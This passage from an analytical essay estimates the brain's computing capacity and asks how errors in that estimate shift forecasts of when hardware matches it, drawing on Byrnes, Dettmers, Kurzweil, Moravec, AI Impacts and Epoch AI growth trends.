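For every neuron at every time-step, this pairs each synapse with each dendritic branch, once for each of the 25 combinations of five recent moments at the synapse and five at the branch.

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and brain-like AI, replied in 2021, objecting mainly to multiplying these numbers together. A synapse sits on one branch and affects distant parts of the cell only through some overall measure of that branch's activity. A program can therefore process the synapses first and then the branches, which takes 10,000 plus 250 operations instead of 10,000 times 250, a reduction by a factor of about 250.

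He likewise argued that a program can keep a few numbers describing the neuron's present state and update them at each step, instead of going back over five past moments for every synapse and every branch. This removes most of the factor of 25. At any given step, most synapses have received no spike for hundreds of milliseconds, and skipping them saves roughly another factor of ten.

The three savings multiply to about 60,000, though Byrnes used 50,000. Dividing Dettmers's total by 50,000 gives 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range. Byrnes asked readers not to treat this figure as his own estimate, since he was only arguing that 10^21 doesn't follow from the premises. In December 2025 he added a note that he was more confident of this than ever.

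The single-neuron models support Byrnes in this dispute. The Branch-ELM uses both of the shortcuts he proposed and still predicts the cell's spikes very well. It adds up the synapses on each branch before combining the branches, and it keeps a running memory instead of going back over past inputs. However, modelling a whole brain this way would take 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is 200 times the total left after his corrections.

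Dettmers had called his figure a lower bound because it left out protein signalling, changes in gene activity, glial cells and much else. He also thought it naive to expect engineers to manage with less, because brains use so much energy that evolution must have optimised them intensely. Byrnes replied to the first point that building something brain-like should be much easier than understanding everything in a brain, but he admitted that this was one intuition against another.

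The evolutionary argument is weaker than it looks, because natural selection favours brains that need less food, not brains that can be matched with fewer FLOP. A cell's chemistry may produce, with very little energy, a result that a chip can only calculate with a great deal of computation. Programmers, in turn, may have mathematical shortcuts that cells cannot use. An efficient brain could therefore correspond to a very large or a fairly small number of FLOP/s.

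### Memory and communication

A processor can only work on data that has reached it. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between a chip and its memory, and the interconnect is the set of links that carry data between chips. Estimates in FLOP/s assume that both are fast enough to keep the processor supplied.

Moravec estimated memory with a rule of thumb that machines throughout the history of computing had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed. By that rule, a computer with the 100 million MIPS he thought necessary would have 100 million megabytes, or 10^14 bytes. That is one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, which he considered about right. If the rule held, forecasters could ignore memory, because any computer that was fast enough would also have enough memory.

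Moravec's ratio of memory to computing speed has not held. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) compares two supercomputers. In 2004, Japan's Earth Simulator had 41 × 10^12 FLOP/s and 10 terabytes of memory, or about a quarter of a byte per FLOP/s, which is fairly close to Moravec's ratio. In 2024, the American machine El Capitan had 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s and 5.4 petabytes, or about 0.003 bytes per FLOP/s. Speed had grown about 42,400-fold, but memory only 540-fold.

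Measuring the brain by memory instead of speed can raise the price of hardware parity by three orders of magnitude. In 2020 a $10,000 chip could perform 10^14 FLOP/s, which is enough to match a brain's speed on Moravec's estimate. But graphics processors of that generation held at most 80 gigabytes, so if a brain needs 10^14 bytes of memory, matching it would have taken 1,250 of them.

That is close to the worst case. A designer could keep much of the data in slower, cheaper memory, and nobody knows whether human-level AI has to store as much as a brain does. Beniaguev and colleagues also point out that learning would change only the input layer of a network that imitates a neuron, because the deeper layers describe the type of cell. A computer could then store those deeper layers once for each cell type rather than once for each neuron.

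Bandwidth has also lagged behind arithmetic speed. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak FLOP/s have roughly tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold over the same interval. Over a decade, these rates compound to about 240-fold for FLOP/s, 10-fold for memory bandwidth and 5-fold for interconnect bandwidth. If data movement is the limit, a forecaster who extrapolates FLOP/s ten years ahead will overstate the hardware's useful capacity by a factor of 20 to 45.

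Dettmers made a version of this argument in 2015. He rated the fastest supercomputer at the time, China's Tianhe-2, at 0.58 × 10^15 FLOP/s, its score on a test that involves a lot of communication, rather than at its much higher official speed. He also expected network bandwidth to double only about every three years. This part of his case has held up much better than his 10^21 figure, because a 1.4-fold increase every two years means doubling in about four years, which is slower than he assumed.

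A separate approach is to estimate the brain's communication directly. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses a benchmark that measures how fast a computer can follow the links of a huge random network. The unit is TEPS, traversed edges per second. In the brain the edges are synapses, and a spike that crosses a synapse traverses one:

TEPS = number of synapses × average spikes per second = (1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14) × (0.1 to 2) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14

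The range of TEPS estimates for the brain covers a factor of about 36, much less than the ranges for FLOP/s, because estimating TEPS doesn't require guessing how much arithmetic a spike is equivalent to. In November 2014 the best computer on the benchmark reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, slightly above the low end for the brain and about one-thirtieth of the high end. At the prices of the time, renting enough communication capacity to match a brain would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour.

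AI Impacts has two main reasons to suspect that communication limits the brain. First, large computers tend to run into this limit, because the number of connections they need grows faster than the number of processors. Second, it estimates that the brain uses at least a tenth of its energy to send signals along axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, and axons make up much of the brain's mass. The brain would probably not have evolved to devote so much to communication if the signals were not valuable. AI Impacts acknowledges that the conclusion applies to computers only if they work in a broadly similar way to the brain.

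The estimate's weaknesses include leaving out communication inside neurons and treating a spike as equivalent to one step in the benchmark. The brain is also much more densely connected than the benchmark's networks, with 3,600 to 6,400 links per neuron compared with 32 per node. AI Impacts expects this to make little difference, because the time the benchmark's search takes depends mostly on the total number of links.

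AI Impacts converts TEPS into FLOP/s based on the design of supercomputers around 2015. Its conversion implies about 500 FLOP for each spike that crosses a synapse. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100, so using AI Impacts' conversion instead can raise the total 5-fold to 500-fold. TEPS is more informative as a separate requirement that the machine must also meet.

Zanichelli and colleagues reach a similar view from experience with simulations. They judge that memory capacity and interconnect, not raw processing power, are now the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains. They estimate the hardware needed at two levels of detail. The simpler level uses integrate-and-fire neurons. The more complex one divides each neuron into five compartments, tracks the electric currents in each, and lets synapses briefly weaken or strengthen with use. At either level, one modern graphics processor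 could simulate the brain of a worm or a fly, and a mouse brain would probably need a fairly small cluster. A human brain at the more complex level would need something close to Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 processors that xAI built, with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP/s.

These requirements are high partly because most simulators update every neuron and synapse about every tenth of a millisecond, so a synapse that receives one spike a second is updated about 10,000 times for each spike. An event-driven simulator updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this reduces the computation by several orders of magnitude and also lowers the demand for bandwidth. The saving shrinks in dense, highly active networks, where tracking all the events takes more computation, and models that follow currents continuously are hard to convert. Little of the software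 for graphics processors supports event-driven simulation so far.

The computing power needed to simulate the same brain, at the same level of biological detail, can differ by several orders of magnitude depending on how the program is organised. Very large simulations are already running. In 2024 Lu and colleagues used 14,000 graphics processors for a human-scale model, though with much simplified neurons.

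### What a wiring diagram predicts

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a brain and the synapses between them. If the map alone were enough to predict what a brain does, the details inside each neuron would matter less, and the lower estimates of computing capacity would be more plausible.

The fruit fly is the best test so far, because biologists have complete connectomes of its adult brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used one to simulate the whole brain with integrate-and-fire neurons that all had the same electrical properties. The number of synapses between two neurons set the strength of their connection, and the predicted neurotransmitter determined whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that control feeding, and experiments on real flies confirmed many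 of the model's predictions.

That is impressive for a model with almost no biological detail inside its neurons. Integrate-and-fire neurons also need little compute. At the 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond that Zanichelli and colleagues give for each neuron of this type, updating 10^11 of them takes 4 × 10^14 to 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, excluding synapses. But feeding is a largely innate response with a fairly direct path from sense to movement, so success there is weak evidence that such simple neurons would be enough for memory or reasoning.

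Also in 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The connectome showed which cells were connected, but many properties of the cells and synapses were unknown, so the team set these by training the network to detect motion in video. The trained model's predictions of how individual cell types respond agreed well with many earlier experiments. The wiring was very informative once the modellers also knew what the circuit was for, but nobody can state the task so precisely for most of the human brain.

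Progress elsewhere is patchier. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, models based on the worm's connectome can now reproduce specific behaviours in a simulated body. This is an advance since 2020, but it is still far from a simulation of the complete worm. One analysis they cite suggests that a purely data-driven model would need almost ten times as many recordings as now exist to predict the activity of even the worm's few hundred neurons well.

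Most connectomes omit molecular details that determine how a connection behaves, such as the types of receptors at a synapse and ion channels in a cell. Researchers can infer some of these details from shape. In the mouse cortex, for example, Holler and colleagues found in 2021 that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. Recording from the neurons is of limited help, because different circuits can produce the same activity. To tell these circuits apart, experimenters have to stimulate particular neurons and watch how the others respond. Nobody has yet recorded every spike from even 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once.

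None of this quantifies the computing power required. As with the worm, the gaps in these models are not evidence that brains need more FLOP/s. Knowing how the brain is organised may matter more for finding the right software than for choosing the hardware.

### Plasticity, glia and neuromodulators

The larger simulations mostly leave out learning. Zanichelli and colleagues made estimates at two levels of detail, and neither includes long-term plasticity, the lasting change in synapses that probably underlies memory. A brain simulated that way could not form new memories. One of the rules neuroscientists have proposed for this change is that a synapse strengthens when its input spike comes shortly before the receiving neuron fires and weakens when the order is reversed. But simple versions fail to reproduce how synapses respond to bursts and to different firing rates. Neurons also grow new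 connections and abandon old ones over minutes to weeks, and no method can reliably follow this as it happens.

Neuromodulators are chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that alter how neurons respond, often across whole regions. Sensors exist for only about 12 to 15 of these and related signalling molecules, and most models leave these molecules out. The roles of glial cells and of gap junctions, which connect some neurons electrically, are also uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can settle which of these details a faithful copy needs. They recommend starting with worms, zebrafish larvae and flies, where researchers can collect nearly all the data from the same animal and see which parts a model can do without.

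These processes may add little arithmetic, because many of them are slow. A chemical level that changes over a tenth of a second needs perhaps ten updates a second, compared with 10,000 for a neuron's voltage. Carlsmith's small allowances for chemical signals and glial cells are consistent with this.

Each extra number that a simulation stores per synapse takes four bytes at ordinary precision, or 0.4 to 4 petabytes for a brain with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. El Capitan, one of the world's largest computers, has 5.4 petabytes of memory. Storing a few slowly changing variables for each synapse could therefore fill its memory while adding very little computation.

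The estimate has more room to rise than to fall. If learning turns out to depend on fast interactions among many molecules inside each synapse, the computing power required could rise by many orders of magnitude. No experiment has ruled this out, and the case against it rests mostly on how noisy and slow such processes seem to be.

### Copying a brain and matching its abilities

Much of this uncertainty concerns copies of brains. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour at some level of detail, from a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the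 memory or report that there was none.

Human-level AI does not have to reproduce a particular person's brain or memories, which changes what the evidence about neurons implies. If imitating a pyramidal cell really does take a Branch-ELM, a team copying a particular brain needs that much computation for every such cell. A team that only wants the same abilities can use whatever arrangement of simple units runs most efficiently on its chips, as long as the system has enough non-linear processing somewhere. It might still need as much computation in total, but the single-neuron studies do not show that it must.

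The same goes for plasticity and neuromodulators. An AI system needs some way to learn and to adjust its behaviour to circumstances, but it doesn't need the brain's chemistry for either. The largest estimates for emulation come from that chemistry.

Memory and bandwidth limit any large computation, brain-like or not. Engineers can partly design around these limits, and AI companies have put far more work into this than neuroscientists have. But a system with human abilities presumably has to store a great deal of knowledge and bring the relevant parts together quickly. These limits are a more serious problem for the hardware argument than the complexity of neurons. A forecaster who dates parity by FLOP/s alone is relying on the quantity that has improved fastest.

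## How many years an error in the estimate adds

Estimates of the brain's computing capacity run from 10^13 FLOP/s to well above 10^21. If computing power grows exponentially, each tenfold increase in the estimate adds the same number of years to the predicted date, so the uncertainty matters much less than the range suggests. The number of years added depends on the growth rate, and forecasters have used very different rates.

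### From a factor to a number of years

Suppose that the hardware a given budget buys has capacity H today and grows by g orders of magnitude a year. After t years its capacity is H × 10^(g × t). It matches a brain of capacity C when:

t = log10(C / H) / g

If the brain really needs k times as much, kC replaces C. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the wait becomes:

t = log10(C / H) / g + log10(k) / g

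The second term is the delay:

delay in years = log10(k) / g

When k is a power of ten, log10(k) is the number of zeros in k. The delay doesn't depend on H or C, so the same error adds the same number of years whether the forecaster expected parity in 2010 or 2060. An overestimate makes the date earlier by the same rule.

| Requirement is higher by | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 18 months | 2.5 times a year | 5 times a year |
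|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^2 | 13 years | 10 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| 10^4 | 27 years | 20 years | 10 years | 6 years |
| 10^6 | 40 years | 30 years | 15 years | 9 years |
| 10^10 | 66 years | 50 years | 25 years | 14 years |

Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is a factor of 10^2 below the top of his mechanistic range, 10^6 below Dettmers's 10^21, and 10^10 below the 10^25 that Sandberg and Bostrom gave for emulating a brain's metabolism. Even an error of 10^10 adds less than a lifetime at any of these growth rates. The growth rate also matters a great deal, since an error of 10^4 adds more years at two-year doublings than an error of 10^10 does at 2.5 times a year.

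AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) uses the same formula to estimate when a machine will match a brain at the cost of employing a person. It assumes that cost is very roughly $100 an hour, or $2.6 million over a machine's three-year life, and that a brain performs 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s. With hardware per dollar growing between 1.16-fold and 1.78-fold a year, the estimates of parity ranged from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future. Both extremes use the slowest growth rate. With the same brain estimate, the fastest rate reduces the 41 years to about ten and a half. A much wider set of brain estimates widened the range to between 31 years in the past and 99 in the future. AI Impacts gave a 30 per cent chance that parity had already happened and a 45 per cent chance that it would come by 2040, without much confidence in either number.

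Errors in the two inputs also compound. Suppose a forecaster estimates that hardware must become 10,000 times more powerful to match the brain and, assuming it improves 2.5 times a year, expects parity in 10 years. If matching the brain takes a million times more computing power than the forecaster thought, the wait is 25 years. If the brain estimate is right but hardware only doubles every two years, the wait is 27 years. If both assumptions are wrong, it is 66 years, whereas adding the two separate delays to the original 10 years would give only 42.

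### Kurzweil's claim that the estimate hardly matters

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, put the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. He acknowledged that other people's estimates were higher or lower, but wrote that differences of orders of magnitude "only shift the prediction by a relatively small number of years". He estimated that a factor of 100 shifted the date by about six years at the time and would shift it by less later in the century. He has since said that a thousandfold underestimate would delay the date by about eight years, a millionfold one by fifteen and a billionfold one by twenty-one.

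These delays are shorter than steady growth would give. With hardware doubling every year, the three errors would cost 10, 20 and 30 years. Kurzweil gets less because he expects the growth rate itself to rise. On his data, the computing speed that a dollar buys doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005) fits a curve to the twentieth-century record:

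log10(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11

The curve reaches 10^16 around 2023, 10^19 around 2031, 10^22 around 2039 and 10^25 around 2046. Measured from the first date, the delays are about 9, 16 and 24 years, close to his round figures. Each further factor of a thousand takes less time than the one before.

He expects this because of a feedback loop in which better computers help engineers design better ones, and the industry spends more on them as they improve. Any one technology follows an S-shaped curve and eventually levels off, but he argues that another then takes over. He counted integrated circuits as the fifth such technology, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He expected them to reach their limits by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace them.

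Recent prices don't fit the rising curve. *Chip performance per dollar*, a study by the research institute Epoch AI, finds that the performance a dollar buys has grown by about 49 per cent a year since 2023. That is one doubling every 1.7 years, whereas Kurzweil's curve has it doubling about every 11 months in 2023 and faster after that. Three years is a short record, and the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 36 to 66 per cent. But Epoch AI's longer comparison gives the same rate, with no sign of acceleration. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016, which is also growth of about 49 per cent a year. At this rate, Kurzweil's three errors would add about 17, 35 and 52 years.

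His projected date is a good test because it can be wrong even if his brain estimate is right. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on AI chips bought an average of about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations a second (operations multiplied by the number of bits in each). For 16-bit arithmetic, that is roughly 9 × 10^13 operations a second for $1,000, about a hundredth of the 10^16 that the curve gives for 2023. With growth of 49 per cent a year, $1,000 would buy 10^16 operations a second in the late 2030s.

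The comparison is rough. It uses peak speeds and leaves out the cost of servers and electricity, so it may understate the delay. In the other direction, Google's best chip did about two and a half times better than the average, and inflation since 2001 accounts for a factor of nearly two. But each factor of two shifts the date by only 1.7 years, so adjustments of this size can't restore the original date. Kurzweil's forecast of cheap hardware parity is running roughly 15 years late, even with the brain estimate unchanged.

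The same chips do far better by AI Impacts' standard, which is the cost of employing a person. Matching a brain on a $2.6 million budget requires between 0.4 × 10^10 and 13 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. The average at the end of 2025 was about 9 × 10^10, far above the low end and about a year's growth short of the high end. The difference between a $1,000 budget and a $2.6 million budget is 3.4 orders of magnitude, or about 20 years of growth in FLOP/s per dollar.

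### Which growth rate belongs in the formula

Price-performance growth is the right rate to use when the budget is fixed, as in Kurzweil's $1,000 forecast or Moravec's argument about cheap machines. It is slower than the other common rates because they also include growth in spending.

A forecaster estimating when someone could first run a brain-sized program should use the growth rate of the largest computers. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, doesn't give this rate, but it gives the capacities of two data centres. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If nothing overtakes Hyperion, the record will grow about 2.2-fold a year, though a rate drawn from two sites, one of them unfinished, could easily be wrong. Total supply is better documented.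 The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Training compute, the total FLOP used to produce a system, has grown fastest. It has risen about fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, and Epoch AI puts the 90 per cent interval at four- to sixfold.

| Quantity | Growth a year | Years for each factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 5.8 |
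| Capacity of the largest AI data centre (from two sites) | about 2.2 times | 3.0 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 2.5 |
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5 times | 1.4 |

The fivefold column applies only if the uncertain quantity is the amount of computation needed for training. Brain estimates are speeds, while training compute is a total that a company can double by training for twice as long on the same machines. Training for longer brings no computer closer to the speed of a brain, so applying the fivefold rate to a brain estimate would understate how many years an error adds.

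Higher spending also accounts for most of the fivefold annual growth, nearly four-fifths of it on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI reports that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold annual improvement in what a dollar buys gives 5.2, roughly the whole trend. A forecaster who extrapolates the fivefold rate is therefore mainly predicting that investors will keep increasing their spending at the same pace.

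Peak speed can also be a poor guide to what hardware can do. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for running AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold. A forecaster who relied on peak operations would have been too pessimistic about running agents. The same approach would probably be too optimistic for a brain simulation that has to move a lot of data between chips, because bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed.

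### What could slow the growth

The formula assumes that g stays constant until growth has made up the whole error. For an error of a factor of 100, that takes a few years or a decade, so the assumption may be reasonable. For a factor of 10^10, it can take half a century, and several things could interrupt growth before then.

Money is the first limit that training runs would reach. If a run costs $1 billion today and the cost grows 3.5-fold a year, it will pass $1 trillion in about five and a half years and the annual output of the whole world in a little over nine. After the 14 years that the table gives for 10^10, a single run would cost about 500 times annual world output. Training compute can't keep growing fivefold a year for that long unless chips improve far faster than they do now or the economy grows explosively. Believers in the Singularity take the second possibility seriously,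 but they can't use explosive growth to predict when the AI that would cause it will arrive.

Chip supply sets a similar limit. Training compute is growing fivefold a year and sales of computing power 2.5-fold, so the share of supply used by the largest runs doubles annually. If the largest run used 1 per cent of supply now, the largest run in under seven years would need all of it. Growth in supply has also slowed. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, during the rush after ChatGPT, and 2.5-fold a year since. Quarterly spending on the chips in Epoch AI's price study rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to about $60 billion at the end of 2025.

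Adding power takes longer than adding chips. The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. Fivefold annual growth multiplies to a factor of 25 in two years, but Hyperion will have only about two and a half times the capacity of Colossus 2. Companies can make up some of the difference by training for longer, giving one run a larger share of a site, or linking several sites, but none of these can increase indefinitely. A thousand gigawatt sites would use more than a quarter of the electricity that the world now generates.

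Physical limits matter mainly for the largest errors. At room temperature, Landauer's principle limits a gigawatt site to about 3.5 × 10^29 irreversible bit operations a second. Colossus 2 peaks at about 2.4 × 10^22 bit-operations a second by Epoch AI's measure, about seven orders of magnitude lower. The real margin is smaller, because multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes far more than 16 elementary operations. Conventional computing therefore can't get ten orders of magnitude faster without using much more power. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle get around the limit, but nobody has built a large reversible computer. Kurzweil thought that limits of matter and energy would not constrain computing this century, though they might within a couple more.

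These limits don't show that growth is about to stop. According to Epoch AI, the trends in training compute, cost and power appear set to continue through 2030, and people who predicted an early slowdown have also done badly. Dettmers argued in 2015 that Kurzweil was wrong about both the brain and the growth of computing. According to Byrnes's reply, *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near*, Dettmers considered 10^21 FLOP/s out of reach this century and perhaps impossible for a classical computer.

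An H100 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so Colossus 2 has already reached 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. It would rate much lower on the communication-heavy test that Dettmers used, but even if its rating were 100 times lower, growth of 2.5 times a year would make up the difference in five years. Dettmers's estimate of the brain's computing power was very high, but his forecast of a century was still too long, because spending on AI grew far more than he allowed for.

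### Fast growth followed by slow growth

In a plausible middle case, spending keeps rising until about 2030 and then levels off. Training compute would grow fivefold a year until then, and afterward only as fast as chips improve per dollar. Suppose that later rate is 1.4 times a year, near the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

Four years at fivefold growth multiply computing by 625, or 2.8 orders of magnitude. If the requirement turns out to be 10^10 times higher than expected, 7.2 orders of magnitude remain. At 1.4 times a year, each of them takes 6.8 years:

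4 + (10 − 2.8) / 0.146 ≈ 53 years

Constant fivefold growth would have taken 14. More generally, if growth runs at g1 for n years and then at g2, an error too large for the fast phase to absorb costs:

delay = n + (log10(k) − n × g1) / g2

| Requirement is higher by | 5 times a year throughout | 5 times a year for four years, then 1.4 | 1.4 times a year throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^2 | 3 years | 3 years | 14 years |
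| 10^4 | 6 years | 12 years | 27 years |
| 10^6 | 9 years | 26 years | 41 years |
| 10^10 | 14 years | 53 years | 68 years |

An error of a factor of 100 still adds three years, because the fast phase covers all of it. An error of a factor of a million adds three times as many years as before. The 53-year total depends heavily on the second growth rate. It falls to 37 years at 66 per cent a year and rises to 58 at 36 per cent, the two ends of Epoch AI's range.

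The middle column assumes that today's computing meets the original requirement, so the whole fast phase goes towards making up the error. If the original requirement is still four years away, hardware needs the whole fast phase to reach it, and the entire delay falls in the slow phase. The right-hand column then applies, and an error of 10^10 adds 68 years. When growth is about to slow, the same error therefore adds more years to a forecast of 2030 than to a forecast of today.

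Growth in this example is exponential throughout, and only its rate changes. The formula would not hold if growth stopped being exponential. If hardware improved by a fixed amount each year, starting from almost nothing, a requirement 100 times higher would take 100 times as long to reach, so a forecast of 20 years would become one of 2,000. If hardware levelled off below the requirement, it would never reach it.

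An error in the brain estimate therefore has little effect on the date of parity only while computing grows exponentially and fast. Kurzweil could treat several orders of magnitude as a detail because he was confident that this growth would continue through the 2040s. For forecasters without that confidence, the projected date depends more heavily on which brain estimate is right.

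## Whether enough hardware brings human-level AI

The date when hardware matches the brain predicts human-level AI only if the software follows within a limited time. In a talk published by the website Edge, Kurzweil acknowledged that this is the controversial step. Most observers accepted that computers would match the brain's speed, but many doubted that anyone would know how to program them.

### Moravec's evidence that hardware sets the pace

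Moravec argued in 1998 that AI programs improve at the rate at which AI researchers get faster computers. His best evidence came from his own field, robot vision. A 1-MIPS computer could track a white line in live video. At 10 MIPS it could follow complex grey patches, as cruise missiles did, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Programs on 10-MIPS machines could find solid objects in clutter, but took about an hour. A 10,000-MIPS machine would need about four seconds, fast enough to be of some use to a robot.

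Faster computers also changed the kind of software people could write. Programs that read printed text on 10-MIPS computers relied on feature detectors that programmers designed by hand. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn the shapes of letters from examples and handle unusual typefaces.

Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI made little progress. Moravec's explanation was that AI researchers got almost none of the increase. Funding fell, the number of research groups grew, and laboratories bought cheaper machines, so a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS throughout the period. From 1990 that figure doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to recognise speech and drive cars across the country. Chess programs, whose developers had always been able to borrow computer companies' best machines, had improved throughout.

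Moravec chose these examples himself, and both vision and chess benefit unusually from speed. He also credited chess progress partly to a handful of good ideas. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought the computers of the early 1970s were already sufficient and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, McCarthy joked that these breakthroughs would require two Newtons and three Einsteins.

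The strongest evidence for Moravec's side has since come from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Researchers were already training such networks in the 1980s, but they became the standard method for image recognition only after 2012, when AlexNet won the field's main competition by a wide margin. Its designers had trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. Much of the method was more than twenty years old, but the computing power and the huge collection of labelled images were new. Moravec had expected learning to matter more as computers got faster. He suggested that manufacturers would train programs on machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside their robots, then copy the results into every robot.

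### The complexity brake

The best-known attack on the premise is *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lays out their argument that to get the software for human-level AI, researchers must understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these was likely by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity.

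They argued that a "complexity brake" slows the science. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because each closer look reveals more variation to explain. Neuroscience depends on irregular discoveries, whereas chip performance doubles regularly. Computers could therefore become thousands of times faster than a brain while researchers still lacked the knowledge needed to program them.

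Gerald Loeb, a biomedical engineer, made a similar argument in *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (Loeb, 2015), using an analogy from space travel. He pointed out that astronomers kept discovering that the universe was larger than anyone had thought, so the known universe grew faster than spacecraft improved. In the same way, neuroscientists keep finding that a neuron does far more than a transistor. Loeb still expected networks of simple artificial neurons to make whole professions obsolete.

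Cannon (2011) replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can scan and simulate a system without understanding it. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this, arguing by analogy that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, a passage quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. The evidence from small animals is mixed. Researchers have not produced a complete simulation from the worm's wiring diagram, but they have used the fly's to predict some of its feeding behaviour. Copying a brain seems to require much more than a scan, but not a full understanding of how the brain works.

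AI Impacts criticises Allen and Greaves for not measuring anything. Without estimates of how fast progress is and how far it has to go, slow progress doesn't imply that human-level AI will fail to arrive by a particular year. The neurologist Steven Novella was more concrete in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He suggested that some problems get exponentially harder with each small gain, which cancels out exponential improvement in the tools. His example was speech recognition, where accuracy had stalled. But by about 2017, neural networks trained on much more speech made about as many errors as professional transcribers on a standard test of telephone conversations.

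Allen and Greaves thought the complexity brake also applied to building AI from scratch. Later events have weakened this part of their argument the most, starting with AlexNet, which appeared the year after they made it. Engineers train networks without understanding in detail how the brain does a task, or even how the finished network does it. Slow progress in understanding matters much less if performance doesn't depend on it. It could matter again if people learn in some way that present methods can't reproduce, because researchers might then have to find out how the brain does it.

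### What the genome can and cannot bound

Kurzweil's reply to Allen and Greaves drew on an argument about the genome that he had defended the year before against the biologist PZ Myers. Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, quotes a press account of the calculation:

1. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, or 6 billion bits, which is about 800 million bytes.
2. Much of it is repetitive, so compression reduces it to about 50 million bytes without losing anything.
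3. About half of that describes the brain. This leaves 25 million bytes, or roughly a million lines of code.

Kurzweil later explained that he wanted to refute the idea that software comparable to a brain would take trillions of lines of code. He wasn't proposing to work out the brain's design from the genome. He added that the brain's structure is repetitive. By his account, the cerebellum contains about ten billion copies of a module with four types of neuron, and the cortex contains about a billion copies of a more complicated one.

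In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) objects that the genome supplies molecular tools, not a design for a brain. A brain develops as billions of cells use these tools in response to one another and their surroundings, and a program that started from the genome would have to simulate that whole process. Myers compares Kurzweil's reasoning to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and concluding that operating systems and computer games need very little information.

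The comparison with a game is weaker than it looks, because programmers outside the processor supply the game's information. A process that follows fixed rules adds no information, however complicated its result appears, because the starting data and the rules fully describe that result. A description based on the genome would therefore limit the brain's complexity if it also included cell chemistry, chance events in development and everything that enters from outside, but Kurzweil's 25 million bytes include none of these.

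Kurzweil tried to allow for outside influence by limiting his claim to the brain before it interacts with its environment. Novella answers that no such brain exists. The visual cortex organises itself in response to sight, the motor system needs movement against gravity, and the language areas need exposure to language. He also points out that the repeated modules connect to the rest of the brain in different ways, and that these differences matter.

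Most of the information in the brain must come from outside the genome. If each of 10^14 synapses stores one byte, as Moravec supposed, the brain holds four million times as much information as Kurzweil's figure for the genome. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), argues that the brain learns no more than about 100 billion bits, which is still 500 times Kurzweil's figure.

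Moravec noted that an insect's genome is large enough to specify every connection among its 100,000 neurons, while a human genome is far too small to do the same for 100 billion, so people must acquire most of their skills by learning. This reliance on learning makes the genome a poor guide to an adult brain, but it helps the hardware argument because engineers might need only a fairly compact learning procedure and a lot of experience to train it on. Fast computers can process large amounts of experience quickly.

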